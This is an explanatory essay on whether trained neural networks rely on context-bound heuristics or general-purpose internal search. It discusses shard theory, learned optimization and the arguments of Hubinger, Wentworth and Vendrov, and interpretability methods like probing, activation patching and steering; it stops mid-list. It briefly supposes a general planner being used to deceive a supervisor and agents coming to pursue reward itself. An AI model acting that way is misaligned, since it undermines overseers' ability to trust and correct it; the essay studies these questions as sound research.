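# Context-Bound Heuristics or General Internal Search in Trained Neural Networks

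## What separates a heuristic, look-ahead and search, and how each can be detected

Researchers disagree about how capable trained neural networks work. Some expect to find many narrow rules, each active in the kind of situation where training produced it. Shard theory, an account of how training forms an AI system's motives, takes this view. Others expect to find a search process that accepts almost any goal and returns a plan for it. Behaviour alone seldom shows which is right, because a rule and a search can produce the same action.

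### What a trained network computes

A network turns an input into an output by passing lists of numbers through a stack of layers. The list at a given layer and position is called an activation, and one run from input to output is called a forward pass. The number of layers is fixed, however difficult the input is.

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains for non-experts how the model processes them. Each layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models, lets every position draw information from earlier positions and then transforms what that position holds. The last layer yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To write a sentence, the model adds one token at a time, running again after each. Transformers can also play chess, and *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in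 a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a 15-layer one from the chess engine Leela. This network treats each of the 64 squares as a position and returns a probability for each legal move.

Training sets the network's parameters, the numbers that determine what each layer does. In training by prediction, the network assigns probabilities to the next token in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In training by reward, the network acts and receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. Both procedures select for good outputs without specifying how the network computes them.

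### One chess position, three mechanisms

Jenner and colleagues illustrate their work with a chess puzzle in which White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The sequence is three half-moves long, where a half-move is one player's turn.

A heuristic is a learned rule that maps features of a situation to an action or judgement without comparing possible futures. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) lists several that human players use: an exposed king is a weakness, rooks belong on open files, and a queen, rook, bishop, knight and pawn are worth about 9, 5, 3, 3 and 1. In the puzzle, a rule such as "give check when the enemy king is exposed" may favour the knight move, while a rule against putting a knight where a pawn can take it counts against that move. A network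 made of such rules would add up their outputs and play the move with the highest score. The hypothesis that networks work this way is known as a bag of heuristics.

Look-ahead means representing later steps of a course of action and using them to choose the present step. It requires only a single line of play. A network that looks ahead would represent the rook arriving on h4, and that representation would raise the probability that it plays knight to g6 now.

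Search requires alternatives. A searching system generates several candidate courses of action, evaluates them and chooses by the result. Shannon described the exhaustive version for chess. For three half-moves it picks the move that achieves

maxᵢ minⱼ maxₖ f(Pᵢⱼₖ)

where Pᵢⱼₖ is the position after White's move i, Black's reply j and White's next move k, and f scores that position. White maximises, and the calculation assumes that Black will minimise. If White has three moves whose worst outcomes score +1, −7 and −6, White plays the one worth +1. Shannon put the number of legal moves in a typical position at about 30, so three half-moves give 30 × 30 × 30, or 27,000 lines. The check-giving rule needs none of them.

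Shannon's scoring function f was a weighted sum of rules of thumb, applied at the end of each line of play. Search and heuristics are often parts of one system in this way, so finding heuristics in a network does not rule out a search that uses them. The two can also conflict. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes learned priors that override look-ahead in Leela.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the definition of internal search that much of the later debate uses. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is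 not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching for a good design.

The definition is harder to apply to a network than to Shannon's program. *Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, observes that familiar search algorithms generate candidates, evaluate them and refine the result, whereas people often work on a compressed version of the problem. A chess player may consider threats that any good plan must meet, without listing whole plans. A network that worked this way would not contain anything like 27,000 lines of play. The transformer design also sets limits, because information moves only upward through the layers, which caps the number of consecutive steps in a forward pass. Layers do not normally share parameters either, so a subroutine needed at three depths has to be learned three times. These limits make brute-force enumeration unlikely, but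 they do not rule out a compact search over a few promising ideas.

*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Its example is a colleague who, over a couple of years, had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and set moderation rules for a website. In a comment on the post, Oliver Sourbut objected that the definition also covers inverting a matrix to fit a line to data, a fixed procedure that weighs no alternatives. The objection is a good one, because a definition based only on inputs and outputs does not distinguish search from a very widely applicable rule. The term is more useful if it also requires the process to generate and evaluate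 candidates, even partial ones.

### Mechanism and scope

Sourbut's example raises two questions that people often conflate. The first is whether a mechanism compares futures, and the second is its scope, meaning the range of domains it serves. The answers can vary independently, as everyday cases show.

| | Serves one domain | Serves many domains |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not compare futures** | A fielder catches a ball by running so that the angle of gaze to it stays constant | A busy person settles on a free time slot first, whether planning a meeting, a workout or a holiday |
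| **Compares futures** | A route-finder weighs different roads between two towns | A person takes on almost any job and works out how to do it |

The route-finder is a narrow search because it works for any start and destination on the map but can't help moderate an online debate. Picking a time slot first is a broad heuristic. johnswentworth uses it to argue that many rules of thumb depend on the environment (here, a life in which time is scarce) and very little on the goal. Scope comes in degrees, so the columns mark the ends of a range. Evidence of search in a chess network places it in the bottom row but doesn't establish how broad the search is. If one component contributes to many tasks, that is evidence of breadth, but it doesn't determine which row the component belongs in.

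The distinction affects how an AI system's abilities would grow. If a network used the same planner to schedule meetings, write software and deceive a supervisor, training that improved the planner on any of these tasks would improve it on all of them, including strategies that never came up in training. If each ability relied on separate rules, practice at scheduling would not improve deception. johnswentworth therefore expects that a system might gain general capability quickly once it learns general-purpose search, especially if it has already learned many general heuristics. Search limited to one kind of task, such as finding routes, would not have this effect because improving it would only improve performance on that task.

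### Reading activations with a probe

Researchers use four main methods to find out which mechanism a network is using. They use probing to read activations without changing them, and activation patching, ablation and steering to change activations and measure the effect on the output.

To build a probe, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations at a chosen layer and labels each record with the property of interest, such as the square on which White's rook will land two half-moves later. The researcher then trains a small model, often a linear one, to predict the label from the activations, and tests it on unseen inputs. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that a high score means little by itself, because a flexible probe can memorise its training examples and even a network with random parameters retains a good deal of information about its input.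 As a control, the researcher can scramble the labels, retrain the probe and see how far its accuracy drops, or can train the same probe on a randomised copy of the network, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela.

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Because the sequence is predictable, a probe could read the tenth term, 18, from the activations at the fourth, even if the model only adds two to its last output. Networks also carry information that their task does not require. In experiments on artificial data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could recover a property well above chance even when it was random noise unrelated to the task.

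A probe may also detect a correlate of the feature it is meant to find. *Searching for Search* discusses probes that appear to detect "king safety" in a chess network but may be detecting the number of pieces left on the board, which correlates with it. A failed probe does not prove that the network lacks the information, since the network may encode it in a form that a linear model cannot detect.

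### Changing activations and watching the output

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces one activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The researcher repeats this for each layer and position. In the chess version, the two inputs are boards that differ by a small change, such as one added piece, and the researcher patches the activation for one square at one layer.

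Copying an activation from an altered input into the original shows whether it is necessary for the behaviour, while copying it from the original into the altered input shows whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. These tests can give different answers. If a later component fires only when A and B are both intact, disrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not bring it back. If either A or B is enough, disrupting A alone does not break the behaviour, and restoring A alone brings it back.

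Patching traces only the difference between the two inputs, and the result holds only for inputs like those tested. It shows where the network holds information that affects its output, but not what algorithm the network runs. If patching square h4 changes the probability of knight to g6, the network uses something stored at h4, but this could be a simple fact about the current board, such as that a rook can reach the square. Jenner and colleagues reduced the risk of mistaking such facts for look-ahead by choosing board changes that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network, so that shallow rules common to both networks would mostly not affect the comparison.

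Researchers ablate a component by setting its activations to zero, or to their average over many inputs, and then check what stops working. To test the component's scope, they can ablate it and measure performance on chess, arithmetic and translation. If all three get worse, they depend on something in common, though it may be as basic as keeping track of word order. When activations are set to zero, part of the damage can come from the intervention itself, because zero may be a value the component never takes in normal operation. Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because other components sometimes compensate for its removal. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which such backups made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect.

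Steering pushes behaviour in a chosen direction. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added a multiple of the difference at one layer while the model processed a new prompt:

h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

Here h is the ordinary activation, h₊ and h₋ come from the contrasting words, and c sets the strength. With this addition, the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" as a declaration of love. Steering works better for some behaviours than others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces much of this variation to example pairs whose activation differences point in inconsistent directions. A failure to steer is therefore weak evidence that a representation is missing.

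It is also easy to read too much into successful steering. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, examined two cases of effective steering, one in a Qwen model and one in a Llama model. The added vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical change in the models' own activations when the prompt sets the task properly. Edits of natural size did very little. A large edit can evidently force an output without recreating the state from which the model would normally produce it.

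Shih and colleagues also give an example of stronger evidence. They trained a model to track a state through a series of moves, edited the state inside the model, and checked whether the model applied the next move to the edited value. It did so in 80 percent of cases in one version of the task and 91 percent in another, against about 2 percent for comparable edits in random directions. These results show that the edit changed something the model used in its later computation.

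Claims about look-ahead need a similar standard. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning in a language model. In forward planning, an internal representation causes a particular later word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the preceding words so that they lead to that word. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop "Austin" from appearing. That would meet the first condition. To meet the second, the representation must also help produce the intervening "is", which any model could supply without representing the city. In the chess puzzle, the corresponding test is whether a representation of the rook's mate on h4 causes the choice of knight to g6.

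To establish search, a researcher would also have to find candidates the network rejected and show that making one of them look better or worse changes the move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) offers some evidence that Leela considers more than one line. To show that the search is general-purpose, the researcher would also have to swap in goals from unrelated domains and find that the same machinery returns suitable plans. Failing to find any of this is not enough to show that the network uses a heuristic, because each method detects only the formats it was built to detect. The case for a heuristic is much stronger when a researcher can write down the rule, show that the network's output depends on it, and predict the positions in which it will fail.

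## The claim that competence is made of context-bound heuristics

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI safety researchers, published the main statement of shard theory in September 2022. The theory began as an account of human values. They argued that people acquire values through a learning process that has much in common with the training of artificial networks, so that studying one could help explain the other. The *Shard Theory* entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate took place, describes shards as computations that steer behaviour and become active in certain contexts, in both biological and artificial networks.

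### How reward builds a shard

The theory assumes that the local wiring of the cortex starts out mostly random, that the brain constantly learns to predict what it will sense next, and that it strengthens thoughts and routines that have led to reward. An artificial network trained first to predict and then with rewards meets similar conditions.

Pope and Turner illustrate the process with a story, which they call speculative, about a baby and a pouch of apple juice. In the story, the baby's genes supply a simple circuit that gives a reward when the baby is hungry and tastes sugar. The baby picks up a pouch and sips, and the reward makes the computations that led to the sip more likely to run again in similar situations. At first this produces only a reflex to move an arm towards a juice pouch in the centre of view. The baby has no model of the room, so it can't act differently when a pouch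 lies behind it.

As the baby learns to predict, it gradually forms a world model, an internal representation of its surroundings that includes things out of sight. At some point the baby happens to turn round while this model represents juice as being behind it, and the old grabbing reflex takes over. The reward now strengthens turning as well as grabbing, and ties the turn to the belief that juice is behind. Later the baby may learn rules about its own predictions, such as making a movement if it expects the movement to bring a juice pouch into view. Such a rule is already a crude form of look-ahead that grew out of the reflex.

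Pope and Turner use "shard" for a family of computations that similar rewards have strengthened. The reflex, the turn and the rule about predicted movements are subshards of one juice shard. Other rewards build other shards, such as one related to friendly adults. A shard is most active in situations like those in which reward strengthened it. "Situation" here means the inputs that the circuit receives from the rest of the brain, so thinking of someone can be enough to activate a shard.

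When several shards are active, they "bid" against each other by changing how likely different plans are. An active juice shard, for example, makes plans that end in juice more likely. A baby that keeps turning back and forth between the juice and the adult gets neither, and mild penalties for dithering would train it to settle on one plan.

The simplest methods of training a network by reward show the same logic. After the network takes an action, a policy gradient method changes the parameters by

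Δθ = α R ∇θ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to action a in situation s, R is the reward and α sets the step size. The gradient term is the direction of change that would make the action more probable, and the reward only scales the step. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent R.

Pope and Turner expect the baby to end up wanting juice rather than reward, because the reward strengthens the computations that ran just before it, and those were about a juice pouch. If an adult with a juice shard considered having a wire implanted to stimulate the brain's sugar circuit directly, they would foresee drinking less juice afterwards, and the juice shard would make them less likely to go ahead.

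### What the theory predicts, and what it allows

Turner has made several testable claims about trained agents. An agent will have multiple goals, each active in some contexts. A researcher who knows which behaviour earned reward in which situations can predict which goal a new situation will activate. Each goal will consist of smaller circuits that the researcher can manipulate separately. Turner thinks experiments on a maze-solving network supported these claims.

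The second claim constrains the theory most. Pope and Turner use it to explain why most people would ruin their shoes to save a drowning child in front of them, while few send the cost of the shoes to save a child far away. On their account, the rewards that built people's concern for children came mostly from face-to-face encounters. Such explanations are easy to construct after the fact, and Pope and Turner show that the theory can't explain just anything by giving the example of people who grow timid near tall sunflowers, which no plausible history of reward would produce.

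Animals provide real cases of this kind. Rats deprived of salt are drawn to cues that predict extremely salty water, and new mothers care for their young without prior experience. In the discussion of the essay, a defender of the theory conceded that hard-wired drives explain both observations better than learned shards do. The concession matters less for artificial networks, which inherit no such drives, but it shows that evidence can favor another explanation over one based on reward history.

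Shard theory allows more planning than its reputation suggests. Turner wrote in 2023 that shard agents "can be very consequentialist", meaning they can choose actions by modeling the consequences. The theory disputes the idea that agents have a crisp search procedure serving the same objective in every situation. So while some shards are heuristics, such as the reflex to grab a pouch, others are not, such as the rule that checks what a movement would bring into view.

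Pope and Turner's shard theory includes a planner. They think people plan by extending a promising plan step by step, with shards scoring each extension, rather than by simulating many complete futures. They also doubt that each shard has its own world model. On this account, goals depend on context, but the shards share a planner and a world model. A network could fit this description and still contain a search with very wide scope. Finding such a search would therefore not refute shard theory, but evidence that it pursued the same objective in every context would count heavily against the theory.

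A commenter predicted that a consequentialist description would overtake the shard description at or below human-level ability. Turner replied that shards gave better predictions even for GPT-4 and for people, and was willing to bet on the disagreement. The terms of a bet were hard to settle because, as Turner pointed out, people who describe an agent as maximising utility often don't specify what structure they expect to find inside it.

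### The hypothesis that heuristics are all there is

One critic of shard theory thought it restated what many machine-learning researchers already assume, that networks are sets of heuristics. Turner replied that the usual assumption suggests a collection of shallow statistical functions, while shard theory is about how interlocking rules gradually add up to intelligence.

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a 2024 LessWrong post, defends a bold version of the heuristic view that also relies on rules working together. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local and interpretable function that a network learns from its training data. One such heuristic adds 5 to a "dog" direction in the activations when features for a dog's ears and snout are both present. Another maps the Eiffel Tower to Paris. Each layer contains many of these functions, and later layers use their outputs, so a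 network can handle new cases by combining old rules in new ways.

The post's title makes two claims. "All there is" means that a bag of heuristics is a useful model of what a network computes. "All you need" means that learning more heuristics, and more ways to combine them, is enough to reach and surpass human-level AI. The post presents the second claim more tentatively.

The definition of a heuristic is so broad that the first claim barely conflicts with search. Comparing two numbers is a simple function and so counts as a heuristic, which means that a search built from enough comparisons is also a bag of heuristics. The post acknowledges this and says that language models may search or plan, provided that heuristics carry out the steps. It leaves open whether the chess network Leela uses general look-ahead or memorised patterns several moves long, and predicts that a decomposition into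 heuristics will work in either case.

What the post mainly offers is a standard for explaining networks. A good explanation must be faithful to the computation, leave out nothing the network used, include nothing unnecessary and be comprehensible to people, perhaps with help from AI. The post then grades success:

- In a weak victory, researchers can break any single forward pass into heuristics, perhaps between a thousand and a million of them, and reconstruct the output from those alone. They may still be unable to tell what the network would do with a different input.
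- In a medium victory, they know the whole set of heuristics that the network uses for a task.
- In a strong victory, they know every heuristic in the network and how all of them combine.

Only the second and third grades would help much with the question of scope. A list of the rules behind a network's choice of one chess move does not show whether those rules also help it with arithmetic.

Some versions of the hypothesis are compatible with every possible finding, because a large enough bag of heuristics can reproduce any computation. The post acknowledges this as its greatest weakness and tries to make the hypothesis more testable by predicting that the decomposition into heuristics will be understandable. It also warns that the published evidence will lean towards heuristics whatever networks are like, because researchers find simple rules more easily than complicated structures.

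A reader objected in the comments that a system can be hard to understand even when each of its parts is easy to understand. Anyone can learn what a logic gate does, but a computer is nearly impossible to understand gate by gate. The reader suggested limits that would strengthen the hypothesis, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five heuristics below it or to pass on no more than 30 bits of information. The post's author agreed that such limits would make the hypothesis stronger but preferred to gather more evidence before committing to any. Without them, the hypothesis is more useful as a research programme than as a claim about how networks work.

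Another exchange shows how hard the claim is to pin down. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is the most common online, and a shift of 1 is the simplest. A commenter cited tests in which language models writing out a chain of thought did unusually well at 13, as would be expected if they had memorised rules, but also did better with small shifts than memorisation alone could explain. The commenter concluded that the models also run a general procedure. The author replied that a rule for moving one letter by one place, applied a limited number of times, would produce the same results.

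Both descriptions may be correct, since a rule applied repeatedly is a procedure. But with the author's version, researchers know to look for components that turn a into b and b into c, and for others that chain them together. Finding these would settle how the model decodes the cipher, whichever description people prefer.

### What would count as a shard inside a network

Shard theory has a similar difficulty with its basic unit, the shard. Critics complained from the start that nobody could identify the shards in a trained network. Pope and Turner had not specified what form a bid takes, how much weight each shard has or how the planner combines the bids. The critics added that subshards of the same shard mostly do not steer towards the same kind of future, which makes it even harder to tell one shard from another.

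One commenter compared shard theory with AlphaGo, a Go program with a network that estimates how good a position is. Shard theory seemed to replace that network with a collection of shards. Because networks learn context-dependent things anyway, the commenter found it unclear what this would predict beyond "a neural network does the valuing". Another commenter argued that the theory did not rule out shards that were small agents, each maximising its own utility function in its own contexts. Turner answered that an informal theory can still yield predictions that others can grade, and had recorded some for the maze network in advance. Turner also agreed that the theory needed more precision.

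In January 2023, the AI researcher Beren Millidge described shards in machine-learning terms, as loosely coupled subnetworks that each carry out some behaviour that earned reward in the past. In his account, each subnetwork activates to the degree that the current state resembles the states in which it earned reward. The subnetworks then compete through an operation such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to one.

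Millidge also described two other ways a network could be organised. Most of its computation might go into interpreting the input, with several interpretations competing and the winner determining the action. Or the network might be one big entangled circuit, in which each reward slightly adjusts all its tendencies. The evidence at the time was mixed. In the image classifier InceptionV1, researchers had found detectors for curves, fur and dogs that were built on top of one another and tightly interwoven. In language models, they had isolated more self-contained circuits, such as one for continuing a repeated pattern. Neither kind of network had learned mainly from reward, which is the case shard theory is about.

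A later proposal defines shards by their origin. *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, a set of short research notes that draws on work from 2025, suggests collecting a network's parameter changes during training by reward and grouping similar ones with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rebuild each item in a dataset as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary would be a shard.

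This closely matches Pope and Turner's definition, because a group of similar updates is a reasonable stand-in for a group of similar rewards. But the method is hard to carry out because each update contains a number for every parameter, so storing enough updates takes a lot of memory, and the autoencoder could become too large to train. There may also be no small set of directions that can rebuild the updates. The notes offer the method for others to try.

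The various definitions would fail under different observations.

| Version | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Pope and Turner's claim about goals | An agent pursues one objective in every context, including those where training rewarded something else |
| Millidge's loosely coupled subnetworks | Ablating any sizeable part of the network damages all its learned behaviours about equally |
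| Shards as groups of similar updates | A few directions cannot rebuild the updates, or undoing one of them leaves the matching behaviour unchanged |
| A bag of heuristics of any size | Nothing |
| A bag of heuristics that people can understand | Researchers find a faithful decomposition and still cannot explain what the network did |

One version of the claim can also be true where another is false. An agent might have several context-bound goals, as Pope and Turner predict, inside one entangled circuit of the kind Millidge contrasted with shards. A test of Pope and Turner's claim is fair only if the researcher decides beforehand which contexts count as similar, because someone who chose afterwards could find a reward history to fit almost any behaviour.

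### Whether shards would last

AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, introduced an interview with Pope by asking whether superhuman AI would ruthlessly optimise one thing or have a mishmash of desires that depend on context. By then Turner had moved to experiments, partly because Turner was tired of arguing online. In October 2024 Turner still judged the theory broadly correct, but wished they had called it a "frame" and listed its claims separately so that critics could attack each one. Turner also thought it fit chatbots less naturally than agents, because it is less obvious what a chatbot's shards would be. The name survives in Team Shard, a group that Turner and Cloud invited researchers to join in December 2025 in *Apply for Alignment Mentorship from TurnTrout and Alex Cloud*.

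In a reply to *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one commenter writes that shard theory describes the decisions of current language models fairly well. But the commenter expects more intelligent and reflective systems to become maximisers of some goal by default, possibly with reward itself as the goal.

Critics support the second expectation by pointing to the effects of varied training. In a single game, many things correlate with a high score, and an agent can learn to pursue any of them. Across thousands of different tasks, very few things other than reward itself consistently correlate with reward, so training should favour agents that represent reward and aim for it.

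A defender of shard theory answered that training can only strengthen behaviour that has actually occurred. Suppose a bug in the game StarCraft gave a million points for a specific sequence of 300 actions. An agent that never stumbled on the sequence would never learn to exploit the bug. The example shows that training need not produce an agent that gets the highest possible reward. It is a weaker answer to the critics, because an agent could care about reward and not know about the bug.

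Shard theory also describes a way an agent could become less context-bound over time. The LessWrong author LawrenceC lists "agentic shards will seize power" among the theory's nine main theses, where agentic shards are those that pursue a goal strategically across contexts. For example, someone who avoids the sweets aisle in a supermarket is using a planning shard to keep a craving from becoming active. Because the craving then leads to no reward in that aisle, it doesn't get stronger, while the planning shard does.

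A toy example shows how much one shard can dominate. Suppose two shards each assign a score to a different action, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. With equal scores, each action has a probability of one half. If the planning shard's score rises by 3 while the other stays the same, the probability of the other shard's action falls to 1/(1 + e³), or just under 5 percent.

Turner himself guessed in 2022 that bargaining among the shards an agent endorses on reflection would eventually produce a single utility function, meaning one consistent ranking of outcomes. If so, an agent with many context-bound goals could end up with a single overall goal. Finding shards in a network today would then be good evidence about that network but much weaker evidence about a more capable successor.

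## The argument that training favours general-purpose search

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues argued that training favours compact procedures, and that for some hard tasks a search procedure is more compact than the alternatives. In 2022 John Wentworth (johnswentworth on LessWrong) extended the argument to search procedures that can be given almost any goal.

### A short search in place of a long list

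Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network that has to get through one long and complicated maze. It could store every turn, but that list would be much longer than a procedure for finding a path through any maze. Training that favours short descriptions might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it was trained on only one.

The compression argument has four premises:

1. Some tasks require a policy, meaning a choice of action for every situation, that would take a great deal of space to write out.
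2. Training favours networks with short descriptions.
3. A search procedure and its objective together have a shorter description than the policy they produce.
4. The network can afford to run the search, and training can find it.

If all four hold, training on such tasks will tend to produce networks that search. They don't hold for every task. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a search would save nothing.

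Hubinger and colleagues also gave reasons why training might not produce a search algorithm even when one would help. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, improves a network in small steps, and a partly formed search algorithm may perform no better than none. Any penalty on running time favours rules worked out in advance. Evolution was under pressure to compress brains because it had to specify them indirectly, through DNA, but deep learning sets every parameter directly and so lacks that source of pressure. Search is more likely to develop in recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly and can store intermediate results between runs.

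### Why variety matters

A second argument in the same paper concerns how varied the training environment is. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose training can supply P bits in total and the environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. The network itself supplies x bits of search in whatever situation it faces, and building a network able to do so costs training c(x) bits. Training spends the remainder on tuning rules and has to divide it among all N situations. Each situation therefore receives

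(P − c(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest. The table works this out for P = 10,000 and an invented cost of c(x) = x².

| Situations (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Total bits per situation | Total with tuned rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

With 10 situations, search adds almost nothing. With 1,000, it supplies everything, because tuning spread so thinly achieves very little.

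The result depends heavily on the assumption, which is rarely true, that a rule tuned for one situation is useless in all the others. The rule that a queen is worth about nine pawns helps in nearly every chess position, so chess has far fewer distinct problems than positions. An environment can look extremely varied and still reward a modest set of rules that work across situations.

### From search to general-purpose search

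Neither argument so far shows that a network would learn a search with wide scope. A chess network could search over moves with a single built-in objective. Wentworth's argument is meant to close this gap:

1. Training presents many kinds of problem, so a network needs generality to score well.
2. Training favours compact networks, and a few general parts take less space than many specialised ones.
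3. Search is only efficient with heuristics to guide it, but a general procedure can produce these from the problem itself.
4. Search divides a problem into subproblems, which are search problems with goals of their own, so a single process that accepts any goal can handle all of them.

Wentworth illustrates the fourth premise with a route from Los Angeles to Seattle. A planner can first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, using the same method with a different destination. A process that could only find routes to Seattle would need a second process for the first leg.

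The third premise addresses the objection that, because good heuristics tend to be specialised, a general search would need a new set for every task and so would be a bag of heuristics again. Wentworth's answer is problem relaxation, which means dropping some of the problem's constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using its solution as a guide to the original.

### How ignoring the walls guides a search

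Suppose a maze has its exit six squares east and two squares north of the start, and a walker can step in four directions. If the walls were not there, the walk would take 6 + 2 = 8 steps. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, ranks each square n it could explore next by

estimated total = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to n, and h(n) is the distance from n to the exit with the walls ignored.

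Two passages lead from the start. A step east would put the walker 7 from the exit, for an estimated total of 8. A step west would put the walker 9 from the exit, for a total of 10, so the algorithm explores the eastern passage first. That passage turns south after three squares. Two squares further on, the walker would have taken 5 steps and still be 7 from the exit, which raises the estimate to 12.

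The algorithm goes back to the western passage. After its first square, this passage runs two squares north and then seven east to the exit, making 10 steps in all. Walls can lengthen a route but never shorten it, so continuing along the eastern passage would take at least 12 steps. The algorithm can therefore stop without exploring the rest of the eastern passage.

Deleting a constraint gave the distance estimate without a rule about this particular maze, and the same deletion gives an estimate for any other start and exit. Deleting constraints also helps with problems such as planning a holiday, where distance to an exit is no use. The habit of settling on a free time slot first, for instance, comes from ignoring every constraint on a plan except time.

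Relaxation shows that general methods for producing heuristics exist, but not that networks learn them. Using it also requires deciding which constraints to drop, and one reader of Wentworth's essay pointed out that this already takes a good sense of how the problem divides into parts. In a maze with walls everywhere, for example, ignoring the walls gives a poor heuristic.

### Whether gradient descent rewards compactness

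In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov (2022) disputed the premise that training favours short descriptions. Programmers like short programs because their time costs more than computer time, but the shortest programs can be very slow. Bogosort, for example, sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order, and ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders.

Gradient descent adjusts a computation with fixed resources, which Vendrov describes as, say, 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. A search would take up some of these resources, which the network could otherwise use for better rules. Gradient descent gives little or no advantage to a program just for being short.

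Wentworth expects training to favour compact policies because a policy that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary. Suppose a network has 100 parameters, each with ten possible values. A policy that fixes 20 of them is compatible with 10⁸⁰ networks, while one that fixes 60 is compatible with only 10⁴⁰. Training from a random starting point is therefore more likely to find the first policy.

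Vendrov replied that gradient descent favours a small norm, meaning a small sum of squared parameters, rather than a short description. A single parameter of exactly 1,000 is easy to describe but adds a million to the sum, while a hundred irregular parameters of around 0.1 take much longer to describe and add about 1. Another commenter had preliminary mathematics suggesting that favouring a small norm might be roughly equivalent to favouring a short description, and Vendrov agreed that such a result would matter a great deal to the dispute.

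Vendrov acknowledged that the objection has limits. Randomised mazes have few regularities for rules to exploit, so search is at little disadvantage there, and even a weak preference for simplicity could lead training to favour it. Training may also produce goal-directed systems that do not search, just as a thermostat only compares the actual temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference.

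After reading Wentworth's essay, Vendrov further conceded that the existence of general methods for producing heuristics was a strong argument for expecting networks to learn something like A*. Vendrov thought the point about subproblems was even stronger, but only for recurrent networks, which can run the same layers again on each subproblem. An ordinary transformer cannot do this within a forward pass, though a language model that writes out its reasoning does reuse its layers for every token. Vendrov still rejected the compression argument as applied to the training methods of the time.

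The concession makes sense because good heuristics reduce the computation that search requires, and a network has only a fixed amount available. But producing the heuristic also takes computation. In the maze, it takes two subtractions and an addition. For a harder problem, solving the relaxed version could use up most of a forward pass, and it might work better for the network to learn the answer as an ordinary rule during training.

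### What the conclusion covers

Part of the disagreement is about the word "search". Vendrov objected that Wentworth's definition includes fixed procedures, such as Gauss–Jordan elimination for solving linear equations. Sourbut raised a similar objection using matrix inversion. Wentworth replied to Vendrov that search means general problem solving, which excludes methods that work on only a few problems, and that the argument about training relies on this meaning.

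Vendrov and Wentworth also classified human thought differently. Vendrov guessed that people solving a problem evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities and otherwise rely on abstractions and analogies, and he considered this barely search. Wentworth thought advanced search looks like working through subproblems and analogies.

How much the argument proves depends on how "general-purpose search" is defined. Vendrov's objection about computing budgets is strongest against a network that enumerates thousands of plans, which Wentworth never predicted. But if the term covers anything able to solve many kinds of problem, a large enough set of transferable rules could qualify. Compactness supports the stronger conclusion, that the network compares candidate solutions, only where comparing them takes less space than storing the rules.

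### What next-word training rewards

All these arguments assume that training rewards planning in the first place. For language models trained by prediction, this is only partly true.

Predicting the next word can require thinking ahead. To predict a strong player's next chess move, for instance, it helps to work out how the opponent would answer. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 forum essay, adds that training adjusts the activations at each position to help with later words as well as the next one. In informal experiments, its author and colleagues at Conjecture blocked the adjustment for later words in networks of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, which hurt performance more in the larger networks.

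However, during this kind of training the model always receives the correct earlier words, whatever it would have written itself, a practice known as teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that this can remove the pressure to plan:

1. Once a model has the correct earlier words, a simple rule can often predict the later ones.
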